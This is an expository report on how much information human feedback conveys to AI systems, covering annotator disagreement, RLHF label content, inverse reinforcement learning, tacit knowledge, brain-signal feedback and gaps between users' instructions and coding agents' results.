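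*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which researchers and paid labellers chose the same one of four options only 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would have given 25 percent. A later team gave its labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and they agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of choices between two options. Better instructions may explain part of the difference. The later team's researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, so people can disagree even when they know what the project is for.

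Some of the disagreement between people's answers comes from who they are. For *PluriHarms*, a dataset on what counts as a harmful request, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Still, models predicted the ratings better when they were adapted to each person, which wouldn't happen if all the disagreement were noise.

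### Which answers reflect a preference?

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They looked for contradictions in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses.

In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical prompts with their responses. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these, or 20 percent. In more than half of the 136, however, the AI's responses were not the same, so the person may have had good reason to change the score. The researchers therefore concentrated on 44 contradictions in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. They sorted these into four categories:

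| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the answer depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A cautious reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
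| Genuine preference, here not yet firm | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask more carefully where preferences are constructed, fix tasks that confuse people, and train on genuine preferences.

The share of empty ratings in this sample, 25 of 44 (57 percent), can't be extended to ratings in general, because the researchers selected cases in which people contradicted themselves. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about a greeting. Someone might rate "Hi there!" 50 one day because it is unremarkable and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it. The inconsistency would then come from confusion about the scale, and might disappear if they only had to choose between two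 greetings.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that its researchers considered equivalent. It found that 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so averaging across people didn't remove the effect of wording. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

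In the paper's most quoted result, removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful.

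There is reason for some caution about the 18.6 percent figure. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3 percent, but the two groups together make 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the 18.6 percent may combine them. The dataset also deliberately favours borderline cases, where a majority vote among five people can easily change.

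A bigger problem is that ratings within a theme should vary if the prompts differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a question about preventing self-harm differently from a request for methods could look less consistent than one who rates everything on the subject 90. This might also help explain why the supposedly consistent annotators were stricter. The examples of identical and equivalent prompts are better evidence of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves the finished reward model.

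Checking for inconsistent answers is cheap. By one estimate, repeating 5 percent of the items in a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would catch people who contradict themselves, but miss someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind".

### What one click is worth

Agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how much information a label contains. As an illustration, suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that two judges find it equally often and make their errors independently. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

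*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.63

This gives a *p* of about 0.755, so each judge is right about 75 percent of the time. A label that was always right would carry 1 bit. At this error rate, a label leaves about 0.8 bits of uncertainty, so it carries only about 0.2 bits.

Reading two 200-word answers at 240 words a minute takes 100 seconds, so the judge delivers about 0.002 bits per second. The expert typist can express 10 bits per second, which is 5,000 times as much. Most of this gap comes from the format rather than slow output, because one click every 100 seconds could deliver at most 0.01 bits per second even if every judgment were correct. The judge's errors account for the remaining factor of 5.

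Other assumptions change the numbers but not the conclusion. A label would carry 0.44 bits at the 77.3 percent agreement rate of OpenAI's separate group. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90 percent of the time, their crowdworkers would have been right only 66 percent of the time, and a crowdworker's label would carry 0.08 bits. If people disagree because their tastes differ, a label may accurately record one person's preference but be weak evidence of anyone else's.

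### Asking for more than a click

The simplest improvement is to ask about each quality separately, since the judge still has to read the responses only once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7 percent of the time about which response was better overall. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety. If the two answers are independent, the same illustrative calculation suggests that together they would carry about 0.55 bits, three times as much as the single overall label.

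People can also rank several items. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. They timed people answering each type of question, then used simulated annotators to measure how many answers the program needed to reach 75 percent accuracy.

| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
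|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word positive or negative? | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Which of these four words is the most positive (or negative), and is it positive? | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the negative ones begin | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking gives the most information per answer, but it takes so long that picking one word is slightly more efficient. An algorithm that chose questions by their expected bits per second cut the total time by more than 57 percent, which is useful but far from a thousandfold gain.

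With longer texts, giving extra detail adds relatively little time because the person has already done the reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) found that annotators took 419 seconds to simply choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The extra 36 seconds yielded about ten highlights per pair.

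A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite became a new training comparison. In human tests, the resulting model was rated 169 points higher than one trained on the plain choices, which corresponds to winning about 73 percent of direct comparisons, though the margin of error was wide. Annotators hardly ever highlighted exactly the same passages, so richer feedback isn't necessarily more consistent.

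An AI can learn even more from a written sentence, because the sentence can apply to cases the writer hasn't seen. Suppose someone is comparing ten settings for a computer program. There are 45 possible pairs, but "anything under an hour is fine, and after that I only care about accuracy" is enough to rank nearly all of them. In a system called LILO, Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn such remarks into pairwise preferences, and a statistical model to choose what to try next. LILO beat methods that use only comparisons, especially when feedback was scarce. However, the preferences in these tests came from mathematical formulas and invented personas, so they were more settled than those of many real users.

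Written critiques help reward models too. With only two possible labels, a model can easily pick the right response for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for giving reasons similar to those people had written, and these models did better than models trained only on labels. Human critiques are hard to collect in large numbers, so they trained a second model to predict the reward where no critique was available.

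Edits show exactly what someone would change, but not always why. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), some annotators wrote feedback and others edited the responses to follow it. Some editors ignored the feedback and instead changed what they thought needed work.

Rubrics, or lists of criteria for scoring an answer, can also help an AI learn more from a small number of choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to generate criteria that might explain people's choices, then fitted a simple formula to estimate how much each one mattered. With just 291 strong preferences, the method correctly predicted 72.8 percent of choices by people it hadn't learned from, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model asked directly. The participants hadn't supplied any more information, so the improvement came from a better prior about what their choices might mean.

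### What more data can average out

A reward model can be more accurate than the people who trained it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats the 71.4 percent agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for models trained on their labels. But if the experts make independent errors, each is right about 83 percent of the time. A model that always gave the right answer would then match an individual expert's label about 83 percent of the time.

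Averaging can get a model closer to that. If judges are right 75 percent of the time and err independently, the majority of five will be right 90 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 more than 99 percent. A reward model doesn't need several votes on the same pair, because it can combine votes on similar ones.

Choosing the right comparisons also helps. Asghari and colleagues tracked where their reward model was uncertain and asked about the pairs that would teach it the most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their model did as well as one trained the usual way on 200,000. If each choice meant reading two 200-word answers, this would save about 5,000 hours of reading. They expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold with a million choices. Without changing the interface, that would match the speed-up Musk hopes for.

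But the choices in this experiment came from a larger AI model, which turned its scores into votes using the Bradley–Terry formula. All the errors were therefore random by design, as they were in most of Wu's tests with flipped labels.

Systematic errors, however, get worse with more votes. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a response with an impressive but broken link. A majority of five will choose it 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost every time. The reward model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and the language model learns to invent links. To correct this, a developer needs another source of information, such as a program that tests the links.

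### The same behaviour, opposite wishes

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. Suppose a man smokes every evening, and an AI assistant has to decide whether to buy his cigarettes or hide them. At least four explanations fit what it sees:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke | He does what he wants most |
| Not to smoke | He does what he wants least |
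| Nothing in particular | He smokes regardless |
| To be healthy | He gives in to cravings in the evening |

All four predict that he will smoke tonight, so watching him for another year wouldn't help tell them apart. Asking him wouldn't strictly settle it either, because what he says is also behaviour. If he says he wants to quit, he may mean it, or he may be trying to please his wife.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It represents what a person wants as a reward function, *R*, and the process that turns those wants into actions as a planner, *p*. A policy, *π*, lists what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Any reward function can satisfy this equation if it is paired with a planner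 that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. Even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. The first three explanations of the smoker are almost as short as a description of what he does. The fourth is longer because it has to include when the cravings come and how strong they are. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which every wish is reversed and the planner always aims for the worst outcome. The mirror image is hardly more complicated than the original because it takes only two minus signs to produce. The result depends somewhat on the language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that sensible explanations must be more complex.

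The problem the theorem describes would remain even if a brain implant recorded how the man decides as well as what he does. The implant could perhaps detect a craving and a worry about his lungs, but the AI would still need a basis for deciding which to treat as his wish and which as interference.

To solve this problem, an AI needs an assumption about how people's wants relate to their actions. The most common one is that people are roughly rational but make random mistakes, so they choose better options more often. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption, which rules out the man who always does what he wants least. The assumption is plausible when one answer is clearly better and the person has read both. But it also implies that the smoker wants to smoke, because he does it every day.

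Researchers can instead assume that people have particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. If the man throws away his cigarettes every morning and buys more at night, that bias would explain both. But this approach works only for biases that somebody has thought of and described correctly. Researchers can also watch people do tasks where their goal is known, such as winning a game, and assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. That assumption seems reasonable for poor planning, but less so for addiction.

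Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them. This makes relying on shared assumptions the most promising way around the problem, although people's judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. One widely shared assumption is that a person who calmly asks for help breaking a habit means it. An assistant that accepts this needs only the message "help me quit", which the expert typist can send in just over a second.

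## Can knowledge that people cannot put into words be conveyed another way?

Some of what people want from an AI depends on things they know but can't explain. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but if she tells a robot to knead until that point, she might talk for an hour without giving it a usable definition of "ready".

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that people can pick out a face they know from a million others, but usually can't say how. He added that the police had found a way round this by letting a witness who couldn't describe a face choose the right nose, mouth and hairline from a collection of pictures.

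If a witness picks one of 32 pictures for each of six features, her choices carry 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion faces. At the expert typist's rate of 10 bits per second, sending them takes 3 seconds. The witness already had this information and only needed questions she could answer to convey it.

### What people don't say and what they can't

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One is relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that they may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to know. The daughter who books a restaurant without mentioning that her father can't manage stairs doesn't realise that the restaurant needs to know this.

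Somatic tacit knowledge is about what bodies can do. Collins's example in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins thinks a machine could do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how imperfect a loaf may be depends on what other people accept.

Collins believes that scientists could in principle spell out the first two kinds. For example, a physicist can write equations for balancing on a bicycle, although they won't help a child learn to ride. He sees no way to spell out collective knowledge in the foreseeable future, but doesn't rule it out. This seems less remote now that language models have learned many social conventions from texts that never state them.

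The three kinds are hard for a learner to tell apart. In the early 1970s, Collins studied scientists learning to build a new type of laser. They had to pick up the craft through contact with people who already knew it, yet he later concluded that much of what they learned was relational, meaning that somebody could have written it down.

### Reasons people make up

People often don't notice that they can't explain a choice, because an explanation comes to mind anyway. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

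In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the related answer, here Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. Most students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or they liked the box.

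*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers have concluded too much from the stocking experiment. The shoppers were wrong about what had caused their decision, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the process of deciding. The distinction seems fair, but an AI that has to predict someone's next choice needs to know what caused the last one. With a faster channel, the shoppers would only have given the same mistaken explanations sooner.

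Giving reasons can also change the judgment itself. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their major. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's description of the procedure for teaching, the experimenter then threw these notes away, and a second experimenter who didn't know who had written what collected the ratings.

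According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). Among students who had given reasons, the correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler think these students based their ratings on qualities that were easy to name.

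When 243 students chose between university courses, those who had to evaluate every attribute of every course also moved away from expert opinion. An AI that makes its users fill in a long questionnaire might have the same effect. But asking for more detail doesn't always hurt. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

The jam result has weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader points out that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. Disagreeing with the experts also doesn't make a student wrong about her own taste.

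Later research partly answers this last objection. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. A few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less happy with their choice. Wilson and colleagues also note that giving reasons is more likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, so an expert may lose less by explaining herself than a beginner does.

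### Learning without being told the rule

If nobody can state a rule, a programmer can't write it into a program. The economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had replaced many clerks but few cooks or cleaners.

Machine learning gets round the paradox by using examples. To teach a program to recognise a face, developers show it many photographs labelled with the right name. The program predicts a name for each photograph, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right name more likely next time. The people who supplied the names don't have to explain how they recognised anyone. In 2014 Autor found the results of such methods uneven, but face recognition is now routine.

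Demonstrations can convey skills that people cannot put into words. Cameras and other sensors record a baker at work, and a program learns to predict her next movement from how the dough looks. One difficulty is that small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations. If the program has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one. After a mistake, the dough may be wetter than the baker ever lets it get, so her demonstrations don't show how to fix it.

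Corrections fill this gap. In a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, the program attempts the task, and for each situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action she would have taken. The program then trains on both these corrections and the original demonstrations.

A high-bandwidth channel is useful here because people's movements contain far more controlled detail than their deliberate choices. Cameras and pressure-sensitive gloves could record much of what the baker's hands do while she thinks about something else. This is a good argument for more interface capacity, though that capacity doesn't require an implant.

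The recording doesn't show which details matter. A robot that has watched only one baker, who is left-handed, can't tell whether making bread requires using the left hand. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) makes the general point that many different models of a professional's method fit the same observed behaviour, just as several explanations fitted the smoker's behaviour.

### Unwritten rules in software projects

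AI agents often fail because they lack knowledge that nobody wrote down. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on specialised software projects with their own unwritten conventions. An agent using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that passed every test in only 19.1 percent of tasks. Giving the agent all the existing code that the correct solution depended on raised its success rate by about a fifth. Having it also write summaries of that code for itself raised the rate by only about another 5 percent.

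In one task, the agent had to set up a system for searching documents. The project wrapped every search query in a standard template, so the documents needed the same template for the comparison to work. This rule was not in any comment or manual. The agent left the template out, and its code ran without an error message but failed all the tests. The agent never looked for the rule, because nothing suggested there was one.

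Jiang and colleagues therefore had agents practise by rewriting functions that already existed in the project, without seeing the originals. Each agent compared the results of its versions with those of the originals and, after up to three rounds of revision, recorded what it had misunderstood. Later, whenever an agent opened a related piece of code, the system automatically displayed the relevant notes.

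| Model | Tasks solved without the notes | Tasks solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved the most and Qwen3.6-Plus hardly improved, so missing knowledge wasn't the main obstacle for every model. Even GPT-5.5 still failed more than half the tasks. On a separate set of bugs in scientific software, agents fixed 31.2 percent with the notes and 27.2 percent without them.

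Jiang and colleagues call all this tacit knowledge, but it fits into short written notes, so in Collins's terms it is relational. Two engineers checked 75 of the notes and gave them an average rating of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness. A developer could have prevented the search failure by typing "Wrap every passage in the search template, because we do the same with queries," which is 79 characters and would take an expert typist about 8 seconds.

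A large project may have thousands of such rules. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how senior engineers have to supply by hand the context that agents can't infer, a burden it calls an institutional knowledge tax. Typing a thousand rules at 8 seconds each would take a little over two hours. Working out which rules the agent lacks would probably take far longer, and being able to send them instantly wouldn't shorten that work.

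*Hivemind* (2026) proposes that AI agents save decisions and their background as these come up in conversation, so that people don't have to write them down. Other agents in the organisation could then ask for this information. According to the paper, this would probably capture only some relational knowledge, and could not capture bodily skill or collective knowledge.

### When a model explains the expert

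A language model may be able to put an expert's knowledge into words when the expert can't. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 conversations that each ended with a pupil's mistake, such as the answer 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. A novice tutor had replied to each mistake, and an expert had written what she would have said.

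GPT-4o turned examples of these replies into a list of steps for responding to mistakes. For comparison, the researchers used three steps that earlier interviewers had obtained from expert tutors. They then recruited novices online, gave each novice one guide or none, and had each reply to five mistakes. The final analysis included 456 people.

Novices came closer to the experts when using steps drawn from the experts' replies than when using the experts' own account. The advantage came mainly from how the experts communicated with pupils. One reason for caution is that GPT-4o also scored the replies, so the scores may be biased towards its own criteria for good tutoring. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the conversations to check the scores.

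The experts conveyed all this by typing a few sentences to a pupil. They knew what to say to a child who thinks the answer is 99, even if they couldn't fully explain how they decided. Ordinary text had enough bandwidth to convey their knowledge once someone asked them for replies instead of principles.

### Signals people don't compose

A brain sensor could collect information that people would never type. When someone sees a mistake, her brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers can detect this change, called an error-related potential, with electrodes on the scalp, a method known as electroencephalography (EEG).

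In 2017, Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues used these signals to teach a robot what people's hand gestures meant. The robot guessed which action a gesture called for and performed it. If a program detected an error response in the person's brain, the robot became less likely to choose that action for that gesture again. The program's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong actions, was 91 percent in simulation and 90 percent with a real robot. The robot learned the gestures correctly without anyone telling it whether it was right.

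If right and wrong actions are equally common, and the detector misjudges both equally often, 91 percent accuracy yields about 0.56 bits per action. A competent assistant makes fewer mistakes, so each reaction provides less information. If the assistant makes a mistake once in 20 actions, the same detector yields only 0.12 bits per action, and about two thirds of its alarms are false.

A user can give feedback without knowing it. In 2016, Thorsten Zander and colleagues showed 19 people a cursor jumping around a small grid. The participants judged its moves without knowing that their brain responses were steering it, and the cursor reached its target in about half as many moves as it did without their feedback. The program classified about 72 percent of responses correctly, which gives 0.14 bits per move under the same assumptions.

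An earlier experiment made better use of speed. In 2006, Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed people photographs for a tenth of a second each and used EEG to detect when they noticed a target. Sorting 2,500 pictures by the strength of this response put 92 percent of the targets among the first 250. If one picture in 50 was a target, the method conveyed roughly 0.6 bits per second. Someone who sorted one picture per second by pressing buttons, with no mistakes, would convey 0.14 bits per second.

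These numbers are small compared with the expert typist's 10 bits per second, but the typist has to decide what to write. A person who wears a sensor all day might react to a thousand of her assistant's actions. At 0.56 bits each, those reactions would contain 560 bits, which an expert could type in less than a minute. They would still be useful if they revealed small annoyances that she would never have bothered to report.

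Decoding inner speech could convey far more. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* that when people with paralysis imagine saying words, their motor cortex produces patterns similar to those produced when they try to speak, but weaker. Three of the four participants used a system that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got between 26 and 54 percent of the words wrong.

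The implants also picked up words that participants hadn't meant to communicate. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the researchers could detect number words in the recordings. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they built another that stayed locked until the user thought of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". It recognised this password more than 98 percent of the time.

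Silent speech spares the user physical effort, which matters a great deal to someone who is paralysed. It does much less to convey knowledge that people can't put into words, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready, because inner speech already consists of words.

### What a reaction leaves out

An error response shows that something is wrong but rarely shows what. If a robot hands its user one of 16 objects and her brain registers a mistake, even a perfect detector would rule out only that object. If she was equally likely to want any of the 16, this would provide about 0.09 bits, while naming the right one would provide 4. Zander and colleagues found that worse moves produced stronger responses, so a good sensor could detect more than whether a move was right or wrong. It still wouldn't reveal whether a user disliked an email for its tone or for a factual mistake.

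The response may be a sign of surprise rather than disapproval. In Zander's experiment it followed moves that violated people's expectations, and an assistant can also surprise its user by finding a better restaurant than she expected. An AI that learned to avoid every such response might become predictable rather than helpful.

Signals of desire have a different problem, because wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, no longer seek food and will starve if nobody feeds them. Yet they respond to a sweet taste with the same facial expressions as other rats, and Berridge interprets these expressions as liking. Rats with extra dopamine activity work harder for sugar but don't show any more pleasure than usual when they get it.

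Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson think that addiction works in a similar way, with cravings growing stronger while enjoyment does not. An assistant that read the smoker's cravings would buy him cigarettes. One that measured his enjoyment might find that he gets little pleasure from them, but he would still have to tell it that he wants to quit for his children's sake.

People also have impulses that they reject a moment later. Someone who gets an insulting email may compose a furious answer in her head and then decide to be polite. If an AI sends the furious answer, it has decoded her thought correctly but done something she didn't intend. Requiring her to confirm each decoded thought, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recommends, would prevent this but slow communication down.

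Signals that people produce without composing them therefore seem most promising for conveying bodily skill and quick recognition. Touch and muscle sensors could capture how hard a baker presses the dough. EEG might mark the scan in which a radiologist noticed something odd before she could say what it was. Reactions from many people might also help an AI learn what a community finds acceptable, although language models already learn much of this from text.

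A brain sensor would add little for relational knowledge. The daughter booking a restaurant has no reaction to the stairs for the sensor to detect while she isn't thinking about them. If the AI shows her a photograph of the entrance, she may notice the problem at once, and can then say so.

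## Where does intent get lost when people instruct current AI systems?

The daughter who notices the stairs in a photograph finds out what to say by looking at what the AI came up with. Glassman (2023), in *Designing Interfaces for Human-Computer Communication*, describes such exchanges as a loop. A user forms an intent and expresses it. The AI infers what she meant, sometimes after asking her, and shows her its interpretation or a result. She judges whether this matches what she wanted, which may change her view of what the AI can do or of what she wants. If she isn't satisfied, she rephrases her request and the loop repeats.

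Glassman suggests measuring a system by how many rounds of communication people need before they correctly believe that it has understood them. A faster channel shortens each round a little, but it reduces the number of rounds only if people were leaving things out to save typing.

### Picturing the result in advance

Language models let people ask for things in ordinary words instead of finding the right menu or command, but users now have to picture a result well enough to describe it. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) define the "gulf of envisioning" as the distance between a user's first idea and a prompt that would produce a good result. A user may not know what the model can do, how to phrase the request, or what a good answer would look like.

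In their example, someone types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. A better prompt would explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a warm toast of about five minutes with a joke and a mention of golf. Their full version has 158 characters, compared with 24 for the short one. Not counting the time spent thinking of those details, the longer prompt would take an average typist about half a minute more to enter, and someone dictating at a narrator's pace about 8 seconds more.

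Subramonyam and colleagues expect most people to start with a short prompt, because planning is tiring and a rough answer is often good enough. These users then have to judge a draft without having thought about what it should contain. The researchers base this account on older research into writing and problem-solving, and they don't measure how often this happens with AI. But their account fits well with the experiments on constructed preferences, in which people also worked out what they wanted only when asked.

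*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and distinguishes several reasons why a user might leave a detail open. The daughter doesn't care which waiter serves her family. She knows about the stairs but hasn't mentioned them. She hasn't decided whether a quiet room matters more than the food, but would have an opinion if she saw two restaurants side by side. The stairs are the only one of these details she could have sent sooner.

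An AI that asks a follow-up question needs to know whether a preference is tentative or firm, but Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish the two. If the daughter says that a quiet room might be nice, the AI may treat quiet as a requirement and rule out the noisier restaurant she would have liked best.

### Details the prompt leaves out

AI models sometimes meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for an AI that explains code, plans trips or describes products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for one task, and checked whether three models met the other half. In 41 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time.

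The models were much better at guessing requirements about format (71 percent) than requirements that apply only in certain situations (23 percent), such as warning travellers about the weather. Their guesses could also change between versions. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with the next, the new one was 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

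Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. As the number of requirements in a prompt rose from 1 to 19, the models got worse at following them, by up to 19 percent. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that chose which requirements to state, and its prompts were 43 percent shorter. Musk expects people with a faster channel to become more verbose, which might have made these models' results worse. The models tested, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, are old by now, and newer ones probably cope better with long lists.

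Newer models still need the missing details for large jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a second language model given all the requirements. The agent then wrote the software without further help, and succeeded only if the software passed every test. Li and colleagues also tested two models without letting them ask questions, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

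| Model | Without questions | After questions | With complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67 percent of tasks after asking questions.

After asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 of the 100 tasks. With complete requirements it failed 25, so missing information accounts for about half of the failures and programming errors for the rest. Slow typing didn't cause any of the missing information, because the simulated client didn't have to type, never got tired, and would answer as many questions as the agent asked.

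Misunderstanding explains some of the loss. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly in 3 to 6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Because this share is small, most of the loss seems more likely to have come from agents not asking about what they were missing.

Real clients are harder to question, because they don't have a complete list of requirements in mind. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated users who lacked some of the relevant knowledge. In one case, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that these payments usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what the owner asks will charge customers twice.

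Each of the 64 tasks had five requirements. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them, but the agent could discover the others by reading the project's files or running its code. When given all the requirements in writing, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64 percent of the tasks. Starting from the user's first instruction, it completed 11 percent on the first attempt and 30 percent after up to three rounds of feedback about what had gone wrong. For all eight leading models, the completion rate on that first attempt was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with all the requirements in writing.

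Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to contain such gaps, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is. They also examined 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents, and in 56 of them the first instruction left out something necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52 percent from the project. Bandwidth hardly matters for these requirements, because a more careful agent wouldn't have needed the user to state them.

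The agents' failures suggest the same thing. In 72 of 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues read, the agent mishandled evidence it had or could have obtained. In 21 of them, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

### The same information in several messages

Intent can also get lost after the AI has received every word. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One of their maths problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the right answer is five hours. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers too early will say three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

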